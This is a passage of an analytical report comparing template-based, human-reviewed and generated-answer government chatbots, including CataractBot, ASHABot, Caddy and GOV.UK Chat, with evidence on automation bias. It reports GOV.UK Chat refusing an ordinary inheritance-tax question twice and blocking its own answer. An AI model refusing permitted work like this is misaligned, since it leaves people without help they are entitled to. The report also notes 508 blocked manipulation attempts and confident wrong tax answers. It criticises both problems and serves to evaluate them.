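Norway's 38% comes from users, South Africa's 83% from the operator and Canada's two out of six from auditors, so these results can't be ranked against each other. The services also differ in subject and staffing, so any explanation of why one did better is partly a guess. Coverage, upkeep and access to staff seem to matter most.

Officials could have filled Charlie's gap on business tax by writing replies in a few weeks, but no approved text can tell a Norwegian why her own payment is late, because the answer is in her file. Fixed answers suit MomConnect better, since the warning signs of a dangerous pregnancy are much the same for everyone. Before choosing this design, a public body should sample its enquiries and count how many have an answer that doesn't depend on the person's records. If that share is 20%, as it was for the Canadian calls, staff will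 still have to handle most enquiries, even with excellent matching.

The same count should show which texts are missing. *MATRI* (2026) describes a scripted WhatsApp service for pregnant women in India that invites them to send questions it can't yet answer, so that its developers know what to add. This is an easy way to find gaps, but it needs a clear warning because a woman might describe a dangerous symptom and wait for a reply.

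Someone has to keep the texts up to date. Ask-a-Question lets users report that a card is outdated or confusing, and a dashboard shows staff which cards get complaints and which topics have no card. Auditors found that Charlie, after five years in service, was struggling with business tax, a subject the agency's phone lines dealt with every day. It's unclear how much good upkeep improves accuracy. Ask-a-Question's matching figure rose from 65% to 83%, but the team was improving both the software and the cards, and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

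A failed answer does less harm when users can reach staff quickly. Frida had a low success rate, but during office hours in 2024, users it couldn't help waited an average of about four and a half minutes to chat with an adviser. Canadians whom Charlie couldn't help faced a half-hour wait, if the phone system offered an agent at all. The Canada Revenue Agency therefore needed a chatbot that rarely failed, while Nav could tolerate frequent failures.

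## Do staff catch the errors in AI-drafted replies?

People describe both approve-all and exceptions-only review as having a "human in the loop", but the two guard against different mistakes. In approve-all review, which some services use, staff read every reply that a model writes, so an error gets through only if the checker misses it. In exceptions-only review, staff see only the questions that the system declines to answer, so nobody checks the replies it does give, including wrong ones. Norway's chatbot Frida worked this way, with welfare advisers taking over when it couldn't answer a question.

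### Two health chatbots in India

CataractBot answers questions about cataract surgery over WhatsApp for an eye hospital in Bangalore. An LLM writes each answer from documents chosen by the hospital, and the patient gets it in about nine seconds, marked as not yet verified by an expert. The patient's surgeon then receives the question and answer and is asked whether the answer is "accurate and complete". If the surgeon chooses "No" and types a correction, the bot sends the patient a new version. Patient coordinators do the same for practical questions, such as those about appointments and insurance.

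*CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports a test with 55 people, who said they trusted the bot because experts verified its answers. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks of the bot's use, during which 318 patients and the people looking after them sent 1,992 messages, and seven experts received 1,797 answers to check. That is only about 11 answers a day for the whole group, but the experts also had patients to see, and verification took 160 minutes on average, during which a patient could easily act on an unverified answer.

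The experts approved about three-quarters of the answers and rejected 18%. In nearly half of the rejected answers, the bot had replied "I don't know". The experts ignored only 1.3% of medical questions, but a quarter of practical ones. Most of these came on the day before surgery, when patients repeatedly asked what time to arrive. The bot couldn't see patients' appointments, and answering these questions didn't reduce the experts' future work because a reply about one patient's schedule couldn't be reused for another.

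Corrections that applied to everyone could go into the bot's documents once a senior surgeon approved them. This seems to have helped, since the share of answers the experts approved rose from 66% in the first four weeks to 85% in the last four.

The experts didn't always agree, though. One doctor approved an answer that a patient could wash their hair 10 days after surgery, and another corrected it to two weeks. The senior surgeon added the correction, and the bot then told some patients 10 days, others two weeks, and others 10 to 14 days. Individual doctors kept changing the answer to suit their own preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate section of the documents. That might work for surgeons, but a public body can't let each official apply a personal version of the rules, so someone would have to settle the disagreement.

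The approval rates also depend on how carefully the experts read. If a surgeon skimmed a wrong answer and tapped "Yes", it counted as accurate. Sachdeva and colleagues also looked for hallucinations themselves and found only five. In one, a patient had typed "Reports?" and the bot replied that the test reports were already with the surgical team, which it had no way of knowing. The researchers don't report whether the experts caught these five answers.

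ASHABot uses the same underlying software for exceptions-only review. Its users are ASHAs, community health workers who visit households in India and start with three to four weeks of training. An LLM answers their questions from official guidelines and handbooks. When it finds no answer there, it sends the question to several auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHAs and have 18 months of training. At least three must agree before the bot passes on their answer.

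*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) reports a 107-day study of the bot with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Rajasthan. The bot sent the nurse-midwives 264 questions, and they reached agreement on 19.

| | CataractBot | ASHABot |
|---|---|---|
| What experts see | Each answer, after the patient has received it | Only questions the bot couldn't answer |
| Experts | 5 doctors, 2 coordinators | 15 nurse-midwives |
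| Cases sent to experts | 1,797 in 24 weeks | 264 in 107 days |
| Cases the experts resolved | 92% | 7% |
| Average wait | 2 hours 40 minutes | 58.6 hours |

By the time an agreed answer arrived, the ASHA had usually found one elsewhere. The nurse-midwives accepted only 22% of the bot's requests for help. They got no pay or other reward for answering, and some thought the questions were too basic. Others were afraid to put a wrong answer on record or to admit that they didn't know. Some questions lacked necessary details. For example, an ASHA might ask for the dose of a medicine without saying whether it was for a mother or a newborn, and the nurse-midwives couldn't ask her through the bot.

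These results show that questions referred to busy people may go unanswered. They are not a fair test of exceptions-only review in general, because requiring three people to agree made a reply much less likely, and a government office could give staff paid time to answer referrals. Exceptions-only review leaves staff with many of the vaguest questions, so staff need a way to ask for more detail.

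ASHABot sent about 1,350 clinical answers that no nurse-midwife had checked. In an earlier pilot, field workers judged 9 of its 299 answers (3%) inaccurate. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,350 would be inaccurate. The number could be higher, because one of the two doctors who scored samples of the bot's answers gave them an average of 85% for accuracy.

### Caddy at Citizens Advice

Citizens Advice is a network of charities that gives free advice on benefits, debt, housing and other problems in England and Wales. Its trainee advisers ask a supervisor about difficult cases. A local group in Greater Manchester built Caddy, an AI assistant that drafts the supervisor's answer.

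Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes a process in which an adviser types a question and an LLM drafts an answer from GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any missing context, and approves or rejects it. If it is approved, the adviser explains it to the client. Two people therefore see the answer before it reaches the client, and the adviser may notice that it doesn't fit the client's circumstances.

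The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) helped develop Caddy and tested it in a randomised trial. Across more than 1,000 calls in six offices, supervisors passed on 80% of its answers without revision, usually within four minutes, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Stanford Law School puts the earlier response time at ten minutes. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

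An i.AI summary, *Caddy*, turns that last result into the stronger claim that advisers were 1.5 times more likely to resolve clients' issues. But the advisers were reporting on their own work, and they may feel as confident after passing on a wrong answer as after passing on a right one. Stanford Law School similarly treats the 80% approval rate as evidence that Caddy was correct eight times out of ten. This assumes that supervisors rejected all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. None of these accounts reports how many wrong answers the supervisors approved.

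Supervisors became a bottleneck in the pilot. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team began to explore letting experienced advisers do so. In 2026, i.AI's *Building better frontline services* described Caddy as live in more than 40 offices and sending answers for human checks "when needed". If that wording reflects a real change, staff may now check only some answers. The trial would then be poor evidence of how safe Caddy is now, because supervisors checked every answer in the trial.

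### Two tools in UK government departments

The Department for Education (DfE) receives about 1,000 outside queries a month that need a reply. Staff used to answer each one by searching briefing packs for the department's agreed wording and copying it into an email, which took about 30 minutes. DfE's *Correspondence Drafter*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a tool that retrieves the relevant passages and uses an LLM, GPT-4o, to draft the email. A member of staff reads the draft, edits it if necessary, pastes it into an email and checks it again. The department expects the finished tool to handle 800 queries a month and cut drafting time to about a minute.

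The one-minute figure is a forecast, because the department published it before user testing had started. The briefing packs run from 20 to 200 pages, and nobody can read a draft and compare it with a pack that long in one minute. The record contains no figures on how often the drafts are wrong or how often staff change them.

The department rates the risk of staff relying too much on the tool as low because a person checks every draft. This reasoning is circular, since the risk is that the person will stop checking properly. The department lists two mitigations, that the source material is already public and that staff can go back to the old process if the tool is unavailable, but neither would help someone notice a wrong sentence.

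The Foreign Office's tool for sorting ministerial and other mail has handled an average of 30,540 emails a month since March 2024, according to FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* (2025). It summarises each email, labels its subject and type, and may suggest a standard reply to a common enquiry or a petition. Staff prepare and send the replies themselves rather than checking AI drafts, and they can overwrite any label they think is wrong.

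One model decides whether an email should go to another department, get a standard reply or be logged as a case. Its accuracy is about 60%. If that figure applied to all the mail, the tool would put around 12,000 emails a month in the wrong category, and staff would have to notice and correct each one. The department doesn't publish how often they do, though it could easily count the corrections because each one changes a label in the system.

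The model is still an improvement on its predecessor, which the department found to be right only about 34% of the time. Elsewhere in the same record, the predecessor's accuracy is listed as 73%. The department doesn't explain the gap, but the older classifier was trained on emails cut down to the part that showed their category, which are much easier to sort than whole emails. A body that relied on the 73% figure would badly underestimate how much its staff had to correct.

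Some errors could also affect how staff read a letter. Microsoft's content filter can block text it classifies as offensive or too sensitive, and the tool then labels the email offensive and leaves it for a person to review. A family's account of torture in a foreign prison might reach staff with that label. A careful reader would see the mistake at once, but someone clearing a long list of abusive emails might not.

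### How errors get past the person checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It can lead someone to approve a false statement, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Drafts make both mistakes easy because an official can approve a finished reply without looking up the rule, which they would have to do to write the reply from scratch.

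Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the experiment, each doctor handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor caught all four. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, so one unusually difficult error doesn't explain the result.

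Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. A public body that asked its staff whether a drafting tool was accurate might get the same reassuring answers.

The experiment was small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would read their replies, which may have made them less careful. But a good drafting tool would probably make errors in fewer than four of 18 drafts, and people tend to stop looking for things they rarely find, so doctors might miss more of the errors in real use. The summary gives no comparison with doctors who wrote their own replies, who would also have made some mistakes.

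A simple calculation shows what these results would look like to a manager. Let e be the share of drafts that contain an error, and c the share of those that staff catch. Then

drafts that staff correct = e × c

drafts that go out with an error = e × (1 − c)

In the experiment, 22% of drafts contained an error (e), and the doctors caught about a third of these (c). They therefore corrected about 7% of all drafts and sent about 15% with an error still in them. A manager who counted only the corrections would see 93% of drafts pass and might conclude that the tool was excellent.

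The same calculation applies to Caddy. If supervisors revised 20% of its answers only to fix errors, and caught every error, 20% of the drafts were wrong and no errors reached advisers. If they caught four out of five, 25% of the drafts were wrong, and 5% of all the answers reached advisers with an error. The published approval rate would be 80% in both cases.

Human checking sometimes works much better than it did for Biro's doctors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites a finding that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because a doctor who dictated a note knows what it should contain. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A draft government reply might, for example, leave out an exception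 for disabled children.

When AI drafts a letter confirming the advice a debt adviser has just given a client, the adviser is in a similar position to the doctor with a dictated note. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports two pilots that produced more than 500 of these letters. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. Those figures come from the charity itself and don't show how many errors the advisers missed. An adviser can compare the letter with a conversation from the same day, while an official checking a reply on school admissions may have only a long briefing pack to compare it with.

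Staff are therefore least likely to notice an error in a draft when they don't know the rule, which is also when the draft saves them the most time. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), by the digital agency dxw, points out that AI won't save time on simple queries if staff can already recall an accurate response, and that users have to be able to recognise inaccurate ones.

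At a large New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). This doesn't show that they catch errors, because rejecting a draft for its tone or length is much easier than spotting a wrong dose. The AI also wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, so it gave staff more to read without saving them work on those messages.

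Experienced users may also check less over time. Several of the ASHAs began by asking the bot questions they already knew the answers to, and checked it less often as it kept getting them right. They said they would tend to believe it over their own nurse-midwife. That is reasonable if the bot is more accurate, but it leaves them unprepared for the occasional wrong answer. Another ASHA twice stuck to what she already believed when the bot was right. Both cases, reported by Ramjee and colleagues, suggest that people checking a system can add errors as well as remove them.

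### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

A rule that requires people to check for errors can do harm if they are poor at catching them. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the rules make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about a tool's accuracy by pointing to the official who checks its output. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that official, who may have had only a minute to read the draft.

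The Department for Education's risk assessment rates the risk of over-reliance as low because a checker is present. Caddy's legal position also depends on a checker. Organisations that give immigration advice in the UK need accreditation, and SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) explains that Caddy meets the requirements because a supervisor at an accredited organisation validates each answer. This protects clients only if the supervisor notices wrong answers.

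The obvious reply to Green is that imperfect checking is better than none. The doctors in Biro's study caught a third of the faulty drafts, and without them every faulty draft would have gone out. This is a good argument for keeping the check once a body has decided to use the tool, but a weaker one for adopting the tool, because the body might not have adopted it without the promise of reliable review. If a model makes errors in 10% of its drafts and staff catch a third of those, almost 7% of replies will still contain errors. Staff who wrote their own replies and made errors in 5% would serve people better, although more slowly.

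A stronger reply is that checking can improve if organisations give staff enough time, train them, show them the sources and measure how many errors they catch. Green proposes that agencies, rather than simply removing the human, should have to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it, and then put their case to public review. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who has to produce the evidence, and when. A public body can easily test its own staff before it opens a service, so Green seems right to require the evidence first.

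### Making the check work

The simplest improvement is to give staff more time to check drafts, and organisations can often spare it. If the Department for Education's tool cut the work on 800 queries a month from 30 minutes each to one, it would save about 390 hours a month. Allowing another ten minutes to compare each draft with the briefing pack would still save about 250. The Foreign Office's consular staff were getting about 100,000 written enquiries a year before they had the template tool. For a service with that volume, a one-minute check of every reply would take about 1,700 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job, and a ten-minute check would take about ten full-time jobs.

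A tool can also reduce the effort of editing, leaving staff more attention for the facts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which errors and unnecessary detail in AI-drafted messages gave doctors more editing to do. Dartmouth reports that adapting the drafts to each doctor's communication style could improve accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%. But less editing doesn't necessarily mean better checking, because doctors may find it harder to question a draft that sounds like their own writing.

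Training probably needs to go beyond a warning. The ASHAs' session lasted about 15 minutes and included a reminder that the bot could be wrong, but some still relied on it too much. Staff would learn more by searching realistic drafts for errors and then seeing which ones they missed, especially omissions.

Caddy shows the source of each answer, so a supervisor can check it quickly. The exact passage beside the draft is more useful than a link to a long page, which a busy person may never open. But the passage won't show an exception that appears elsewhere in the guidance. For common subjects, a short checklist of exceptions could give the official something specific to look for.

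Organisations can find out whether any of this works by planting errors. Airport security already does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. A correspondence team could occasionally receive a draft with a deliberate mistake, and the software would stop it from being sent whether or not anyone noticed. The share of planted errors that staff catch is an estimate of c. If they also correct x real errors in the same period, the number of real errors that went out is roughly

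x × (1 − c) / c

Suppose staff catch 40 of 50 planted errors and correct 200 real ones. About 50 more real errors probably went out in replies. If staff had caught only 20 of the planted errors, the estimate would be 300. Both estimates assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Because 50 is a small sample, the number that went out could plausibly be from 25 to 100 even when staff catch 40.

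The measurement also makes it much easier to interpret override rates, meaning how often staff change or reject the machine's suggestions. Corrections could fall because the drafts have improved or because staff have stopped reading them. If staff still catch as many planted errors as before, better drafts are the likely explanation. If they catch fewer, the team should slow down or shorten checking shifts.

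Checking the same answer hundreds of times wastes staff time, and people get worse at it. Sachdeva and colleagues propose storing answers that experts have repeatedly approved, so that the bot can send them without another check. Caddy's team similarly plans a bank of "100% accurate" answers that might eventually go straight to the public. Staff approve every reply in both systems, but both could come to use approved templates for their most common questions. Staff could then spend an hour checking a text that thousands of people will read, instead of a minute on each reply.

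## Is it safer to select an approved answer or to write one from official guidance?

With template services and staff review, an official approves each answer before the public sees it. In GOV.UK Chat, an LLM writes each reply from GOV.UK pages, and no one reads it before the user does. The Government Digital Service (GDS) began work on the chatbot in 2023 and has published enough about its design and results to make it a useful test of grounded generation.

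### How GOV.UK Chat writes an answer

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. GDS leaves out types of document that are likely to contain personal data, along with other unsuitable material. In October 2025 that left about 100,000 pages, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the tool's official transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which GDS belongs to. DSIT has since put the figure at 80,000. Software splits the pages at their headings into about 700,000 short passages and stores a vector for each. Each passage keeps its headings, because a paragraph that begins "You can apply if" is useless without the name of the benefit.

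Suppose a father asks, "My salary is going up from £99,000 to £100,000. Will I lose Tax-Free Childcare?" Under this scheme, the government adds £2 for every £8 that a working parent pays into a childcare account. The transparency record and GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describe how GOV.UK Chat handles such a question.

Software first checks the question for anything formatted like a phone number, email address or card number. If it finds one, it rejects the whole question and tells the user.

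An LLM then classifies the question and selects a response strategy from a predefined set. It might identify a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that GOV.UK content can answer. This router resembles template matching because the model has to pick from a list, but the list contains ways of responding instead of finished answers. If the question is ambiguous, Chat can ask the user to clarify. A separate check blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything.

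For the father's question, the service searches for passages with a similar meaning and adjusts the ranking to favour current, authoritative guidance. The LLM receives the top-ranked passages and is told to answer only from them and cite the pages it used. If they answer only part of the question, it can give a partial answer. Another LLM then checks the reply for advice, tone and quality, and the father sees it only if it passes.

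A mistake at any of these steps can make the answer wrong or incomplete. If the search misses the passage with the scheme's income limit, the model may write a fluent reply that omits it. Comparing the reply with the retrieved passages won't reveal the omission, because the limit isn't in them either. GDS sensibly scores "groundedness", whether a reply follows the retrieved text, separately from factual accuracy and completeness.

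The transparency record's entry on human review describes users checking the linked pages themselves. This leaves the checking to the people who know the rules least, and GDS's earlier research found that some of them think a GOV.UK answer can't be wrong.

### What the pilots measured

GDS ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people had access to Chat in the GOV.UK app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions. The main results are in GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

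| Measure | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90%, up from 76% | Answers "across all topics" |
| Answer rate | 88% | Questions within the scope of GOV.UK guidance |
| Average time | 10.7 seconds | One answer |
| Users who found it useful | 73% | Follow-up survey of app users |
| Attempts to manipulate the model | 508, all blocked | Both pilots |

Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers. They counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so a true but incomplete answer failed. GDS says many of the inaccurate answers answered only part of the question. Not all of the 10% that failed were therefore false, and probably only a minority were.

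This standard is demanding, but GDS applied it to its own product. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that the government also relies on "independent evaluation" but gave no results from it. The automated tools include LLMs that judge other LLMs' answers, and the judging model may miss the same exception that the answering model left out. GDS doesn't report how many answers were scored only by software.

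The 76% and the later 90% may not be directly comparable either. The web pilot used OpenAI's GPT-4o and reached users through links on 30 business pages, as ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reported. The app pilot used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and covered all of GOV.UK's guidance. GDS calls the 76% its earliest benchmark and doesn't say which questions it used. Chat has almost certainly improved, but a change in the questions could have made the improvement look larger or smaller than it was.

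The satisfaction figures are even weaker. GDS lists 45 survey responses for the app study, and 33 out of 45 is 73%. If the 73% figure comes from those responses, the true share could plausibly be between about 60% and 85%.

Users were happier when GDS simulated faster answers. Chat could show the first sentences while the model writes the rest, but people would then read text before the final check had finished. GDS says it would have to redesign some of its safety checks to allow this.

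### Does Chat fully answer 79% of questions?

Multiplying the answer rate by the accuracy gives 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792, which suggests that about 79% of in-scope questions get a full and accurate answer. The multiplication is valid only in this form:

P(answered and accurate) = P(answered) × P(accurate, given an answer)

Both probabilities have to describe the same in-scope questions. The 88% describes in-scope questions, and the 90% may too, because GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot. But GDS doesn't say that the 90% came from that review, or that both figures describe the same version of Chat.

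If the accuracy score instead covered every in-scope question, and assessors could mark a refusal as accurate, the share of questions with a full and accurate answer could be from 78% to 88%. If the score came from a separate set of test questions, the share could be outside that range. About 79% is a reasonable estimate, but GDS has not published that figure.

The 79% figure, even if confirmed, covers only in-scope questions. Those 1,338 questions are about half of the 2,670 that app users asked. If they were all the in-scope questions in the pilot, only about 40% of all questions got a full and accurate answer. However, GDS may have reviewed only a sample, and some of the other messages were presumably greetings or attempts to manipulate the model.

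### Why these figures can't be ranked against the consular service's

The supplier of the Foreign Office's consular service reported that 95% of suggested answers were correct, but that figure covers only people who received a template and then spoke to staff. GDS's 90% figure comes from reviewing answers whether or not the user contacted anyone afterwards. The consular figure measures whether the service suggested the right text, while GDS also checked whether the text was complete. A service for travellers also gets a much narrower range of questions than one that covers the whole of government.

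A fair comparison would put the same real questions to both designs and have the same experts score the replies as complete, incomplete, wrong or referred. The testers would need about 430 answers from each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% accuracy.

Templates are not necessarily safer. The invented template service described earlier sent 87 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, mostly because it answered a fifth of the questions that no template covered. If GDS's two figures share a denominator, Chat sends about 88 inaccurate answers per 1,000 in-scope questions. The similarity is a coincidence, since the template figures are invented, but the example shows that a template service must be good at recognising questions its templates don't cover to be safer.

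### Errors since the launch

GDS released Chat to GOV.UK app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and Chat was performing as it had in the pilot, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

Criticism began the next day, when The Times published answers that Chat had given to Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer who founded the think tank Tax Policy Associates. In one exchange, Neidle asked whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his Tax-Free Childcare. Chat replied that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit", according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*.

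The scheme does have an income limit of £100,000 a year for each parent, as HMRC, the UK's tax authority, confirms in *Make the most of Playday with Tax-Free Childcare*. Someone who earns exactly £100,000 still qualifies, so Chat's conclusion could be right even though its reason was false. But a parent at the limit who believed that reason might accept another £1,000 in pay and lose up to £2,000 a year for each child.

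Later accounts describe the mistake as an omission. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, a consultancy's commentary, paraphrases the reply as saying that no limit affected the person at that level. But if LBC's quotation is exact, Chat denied that there was any limit. The commentary rightly adds that eligibility depends on adjusted net income, which includes more than salary. A father with a £100,000 salary and some taxable savings interest could already be over the limit, and Chat didn't ask about other income.

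DSIT rejected Neidle's criticism and said Chat had responded appropriately to his questions, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. That claim is easier to defend for Chat's conclusion than for the reason it gave. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told The Times that Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". He may be right about some helplines, given how badly Canadian tax agents did when auditors phoned them, but the accuracy score doesn't compare Chat with British staff.

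The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) also tested Chat in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises Chat's answer on whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But Chat told the group that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. This is wrong as a general rule, because the law usually treats a gift as a sale at market value.

The group also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter fuel payment. Chat's answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." The £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so the answer could be wrong for anyone with other income, though further down Chat suggested that the user check this. The group thought Chat's accuracy on tax was below 90%, but it had tested only a few questions.

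Some of Chat's problems come from caution. *Government launches AI chatbot*, by the UK consumer organisation Which?, describes a reporter asking Chat how to reduce inheritance tax. Chat refused twice, and the third time it said its reply had failed the content guidelines. Apparently, the final check had blocked an answer Chat had already written. On rental income, Chat gave the correct tax-free allowance and reporting limits but left out the option of deducting actual expenses instead of claiming the allowance.

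Which? also points out that a user who follows a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice only if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be seriously unfair. The app's repeated warnings to check its answers may protect the government more than the user, because Which? thinks they make a user unlikely to succeed in arguing that HMRC is bound.

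Chat can't pass users to staff, so anyone it can't help has to find the right phone number and start again. In its pilots, GDS found that some people wanted an adviser who could see their records. In March 2026 it described a handover within the same chat as a longer-term aim, and in May it was still exploring how to help people who need to contact a department. The US Department of Veterans Affairs launched a chatbot in August that also couldn't pass users to staff, though it planned to add live agents later in the year, according to FedScoop's *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year*.

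### The case for approved text

Neidle's childcare question shows why officials might prefer to approve answers in advance. A specialist writing a template on Tax-Free Childcare would almost certainly include the £100,000 limit, and a colleague could check for it before anyone relied on the text. The template would give the father the rule and leave him to work out whether he qualified, which is less convenient but avoids a confident "yes" or "no" based on incomplete facts. The same is true of the winter fuel question.

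Templates are simple to audit because the service only has to record which version of which template it sent. If officials find a mistake, they can count everyone who received it and perhaps contact them. GDS keeps Chat's questions and answers for 12 months, so it can investigate too, but the wording varies between users. Someone would have to read thousands of replies, or trust another model to read them, to find out how many people received the wrong childcare rule.

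Templates are also simpler to correct, because an official can add a missing sentence and every later user will see it. GDS says it can't make one-off fixes for particular questions because Chat covers so much guidance that each improvement has to work generally. It can rewrite the underlying page, but the model may still leave the sentence out. A change to the search or the instructions might fix the childcare answer but make an answer about pensions worse, so GDS has to test the whole system again.

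Approved text can also be translated in advance. Chat offers no translation because, as Which? reports, the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. A template service could offer its 50 most important replies in Polish or Urdu after a translator had checked each one.

### The case for generated answers

Writing templates for the whole of GOV.UK would take about 240 people a year, even if each of its 80,000 guidance pages answered only five questions and each template took an hour. Officials wouldn't need them all, since demand is concentrated on tax, driving and benefits. But if they wrote only the common ones, people with unusual questions would get no answer from the service, and those are often the people who can't find one by searching.

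A chat service that writes its answers from guidance can also handle combinations of circumstances. A new mother may ask what help she can get, and the answer could involve maternity pay, childcare and benefits from several departments, and depend on whether she is self-employed, has a partner or recently moved to the UK. Ten such yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations. A template can list all the rules, but she would have to work out which ones apply to her. A generated answer can leave out the irrelevant rules, but it may also omit a relevant one by mistake.

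Answers written from guidance are also easier to keep up to date. GOV.UK's publishing system sends each new or revised page to Chat's search index, so Chat can use a new benefit rate without anyone rewriting a reply. In a template service, an official has to remember to update every text that contains the old rate.

A strict service can also drive people to worse sources. In October 2026, Rees reported in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* that HMRC had traced wrong VAT deadlines in AI-generated summaries to a website whose error had spread to other sites and social media. GDS says Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. If so, someone who would otherwise ask one of those assistants may be safer with Chat, even if a perfect template would have been safer still.

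DSIT's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* claims that Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. Calls would not necessarily fall by half, as Norway's experience with Frida showed, but a service limited to a few hundred templates could probably answer a smaller share of questions.

Other governments have also chosen to generate answers. Singapore began the final test of chat.gov.sg in July 2026. The chatbot answers in four languages from official sources, while officers still handle complicated and personal cases, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*. The US launched America.gov in September and plans to let people use it for tasks such as passport applications next year, according to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*. These choices show that generation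 is practical and popular with governments, but they don't show whether it is safe.

A more formal comparison also favours generation. *Evaluating chatbot architectures for public service delivery* (Papadopoulos, Alexopoulos and Charalabidis, 2025) assessed four chatbot designs against 15 criteria, including legal compliance, safety and personalisation. No design was best on every criterion, but hybrid systems with grounded generation were the most balanced. A service that handles arrests abroad might reasonably give one of those criteria much more weight than overall balance.

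### Do better models weaken the case for templates?

Models are much better at government questions than they were when New York launched MyCity. Researchers at the UK Health Security Agency tested 24 models on 8,090 multiple-choice questions based on official health guidance (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025, *Healthy LLMs?*). Three of the models chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. People with a search engine and about two minutes per question scored 88%.

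When the models had to write their own answers to a reviewed sample of the same questions, none scored above 75%. This is limited evidence for selecting answers instead of writing them. The multiple-choice list always included the correct answer, which a template library often won't. The scoring also differed, because another LLM judged whether the written answers agreed with the guidance. And the models had no access to the guidance while answering, whereas Chat retrieves it first. The study supports grounding at least as much as it supports templates, and the models it tested are now old.

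For a more recent study, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks from July 2026. The chatbots were often accurate and resisted common misinformation, but they sometimes gave old figures as current, changed their answers from one day to the next, or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

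The five models were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, more than a year after it had risen to £9.95. Gemini also calculated small-boat arrivals for the first half of 2026 by subtracting July's arrivals from a running total, but mistakenly included 1 August.

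Retrieving current pages should prevent many of the outdated figures. It will do less about missing exceptions, because the pages themselves may leave them out, as when a page about England doesn't mention Scotland. Chat also doesn't use HMRC's detailed manuals, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), so even a perfect model would lack some of the rules. A better model also can't take a father's savings interest into account unless Chat asks about it. Newer models may be better at detecting when a question like this is needed, and that is probably where they could help Chat most.

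Better models help template services too, by recognising more of the questions that no template answers. But changing models has an extra drawback for services that generate answers, because it can alter the wording of every reply. GDS built Chat so that it could switch models easily, and each switch requires new tests. In a template service, a new model may change which texts are chosen but not their wording.

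The number of users also matters. DSIT says that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day. If Chat answered half that many questions with a 1% error rate, it would give 500 wrong answers a day. That might be acceptable for most subjects, especially if the alternative is a long wait or a worse chatbot, but it would not be for questions about whether a deportation deadline has passed.

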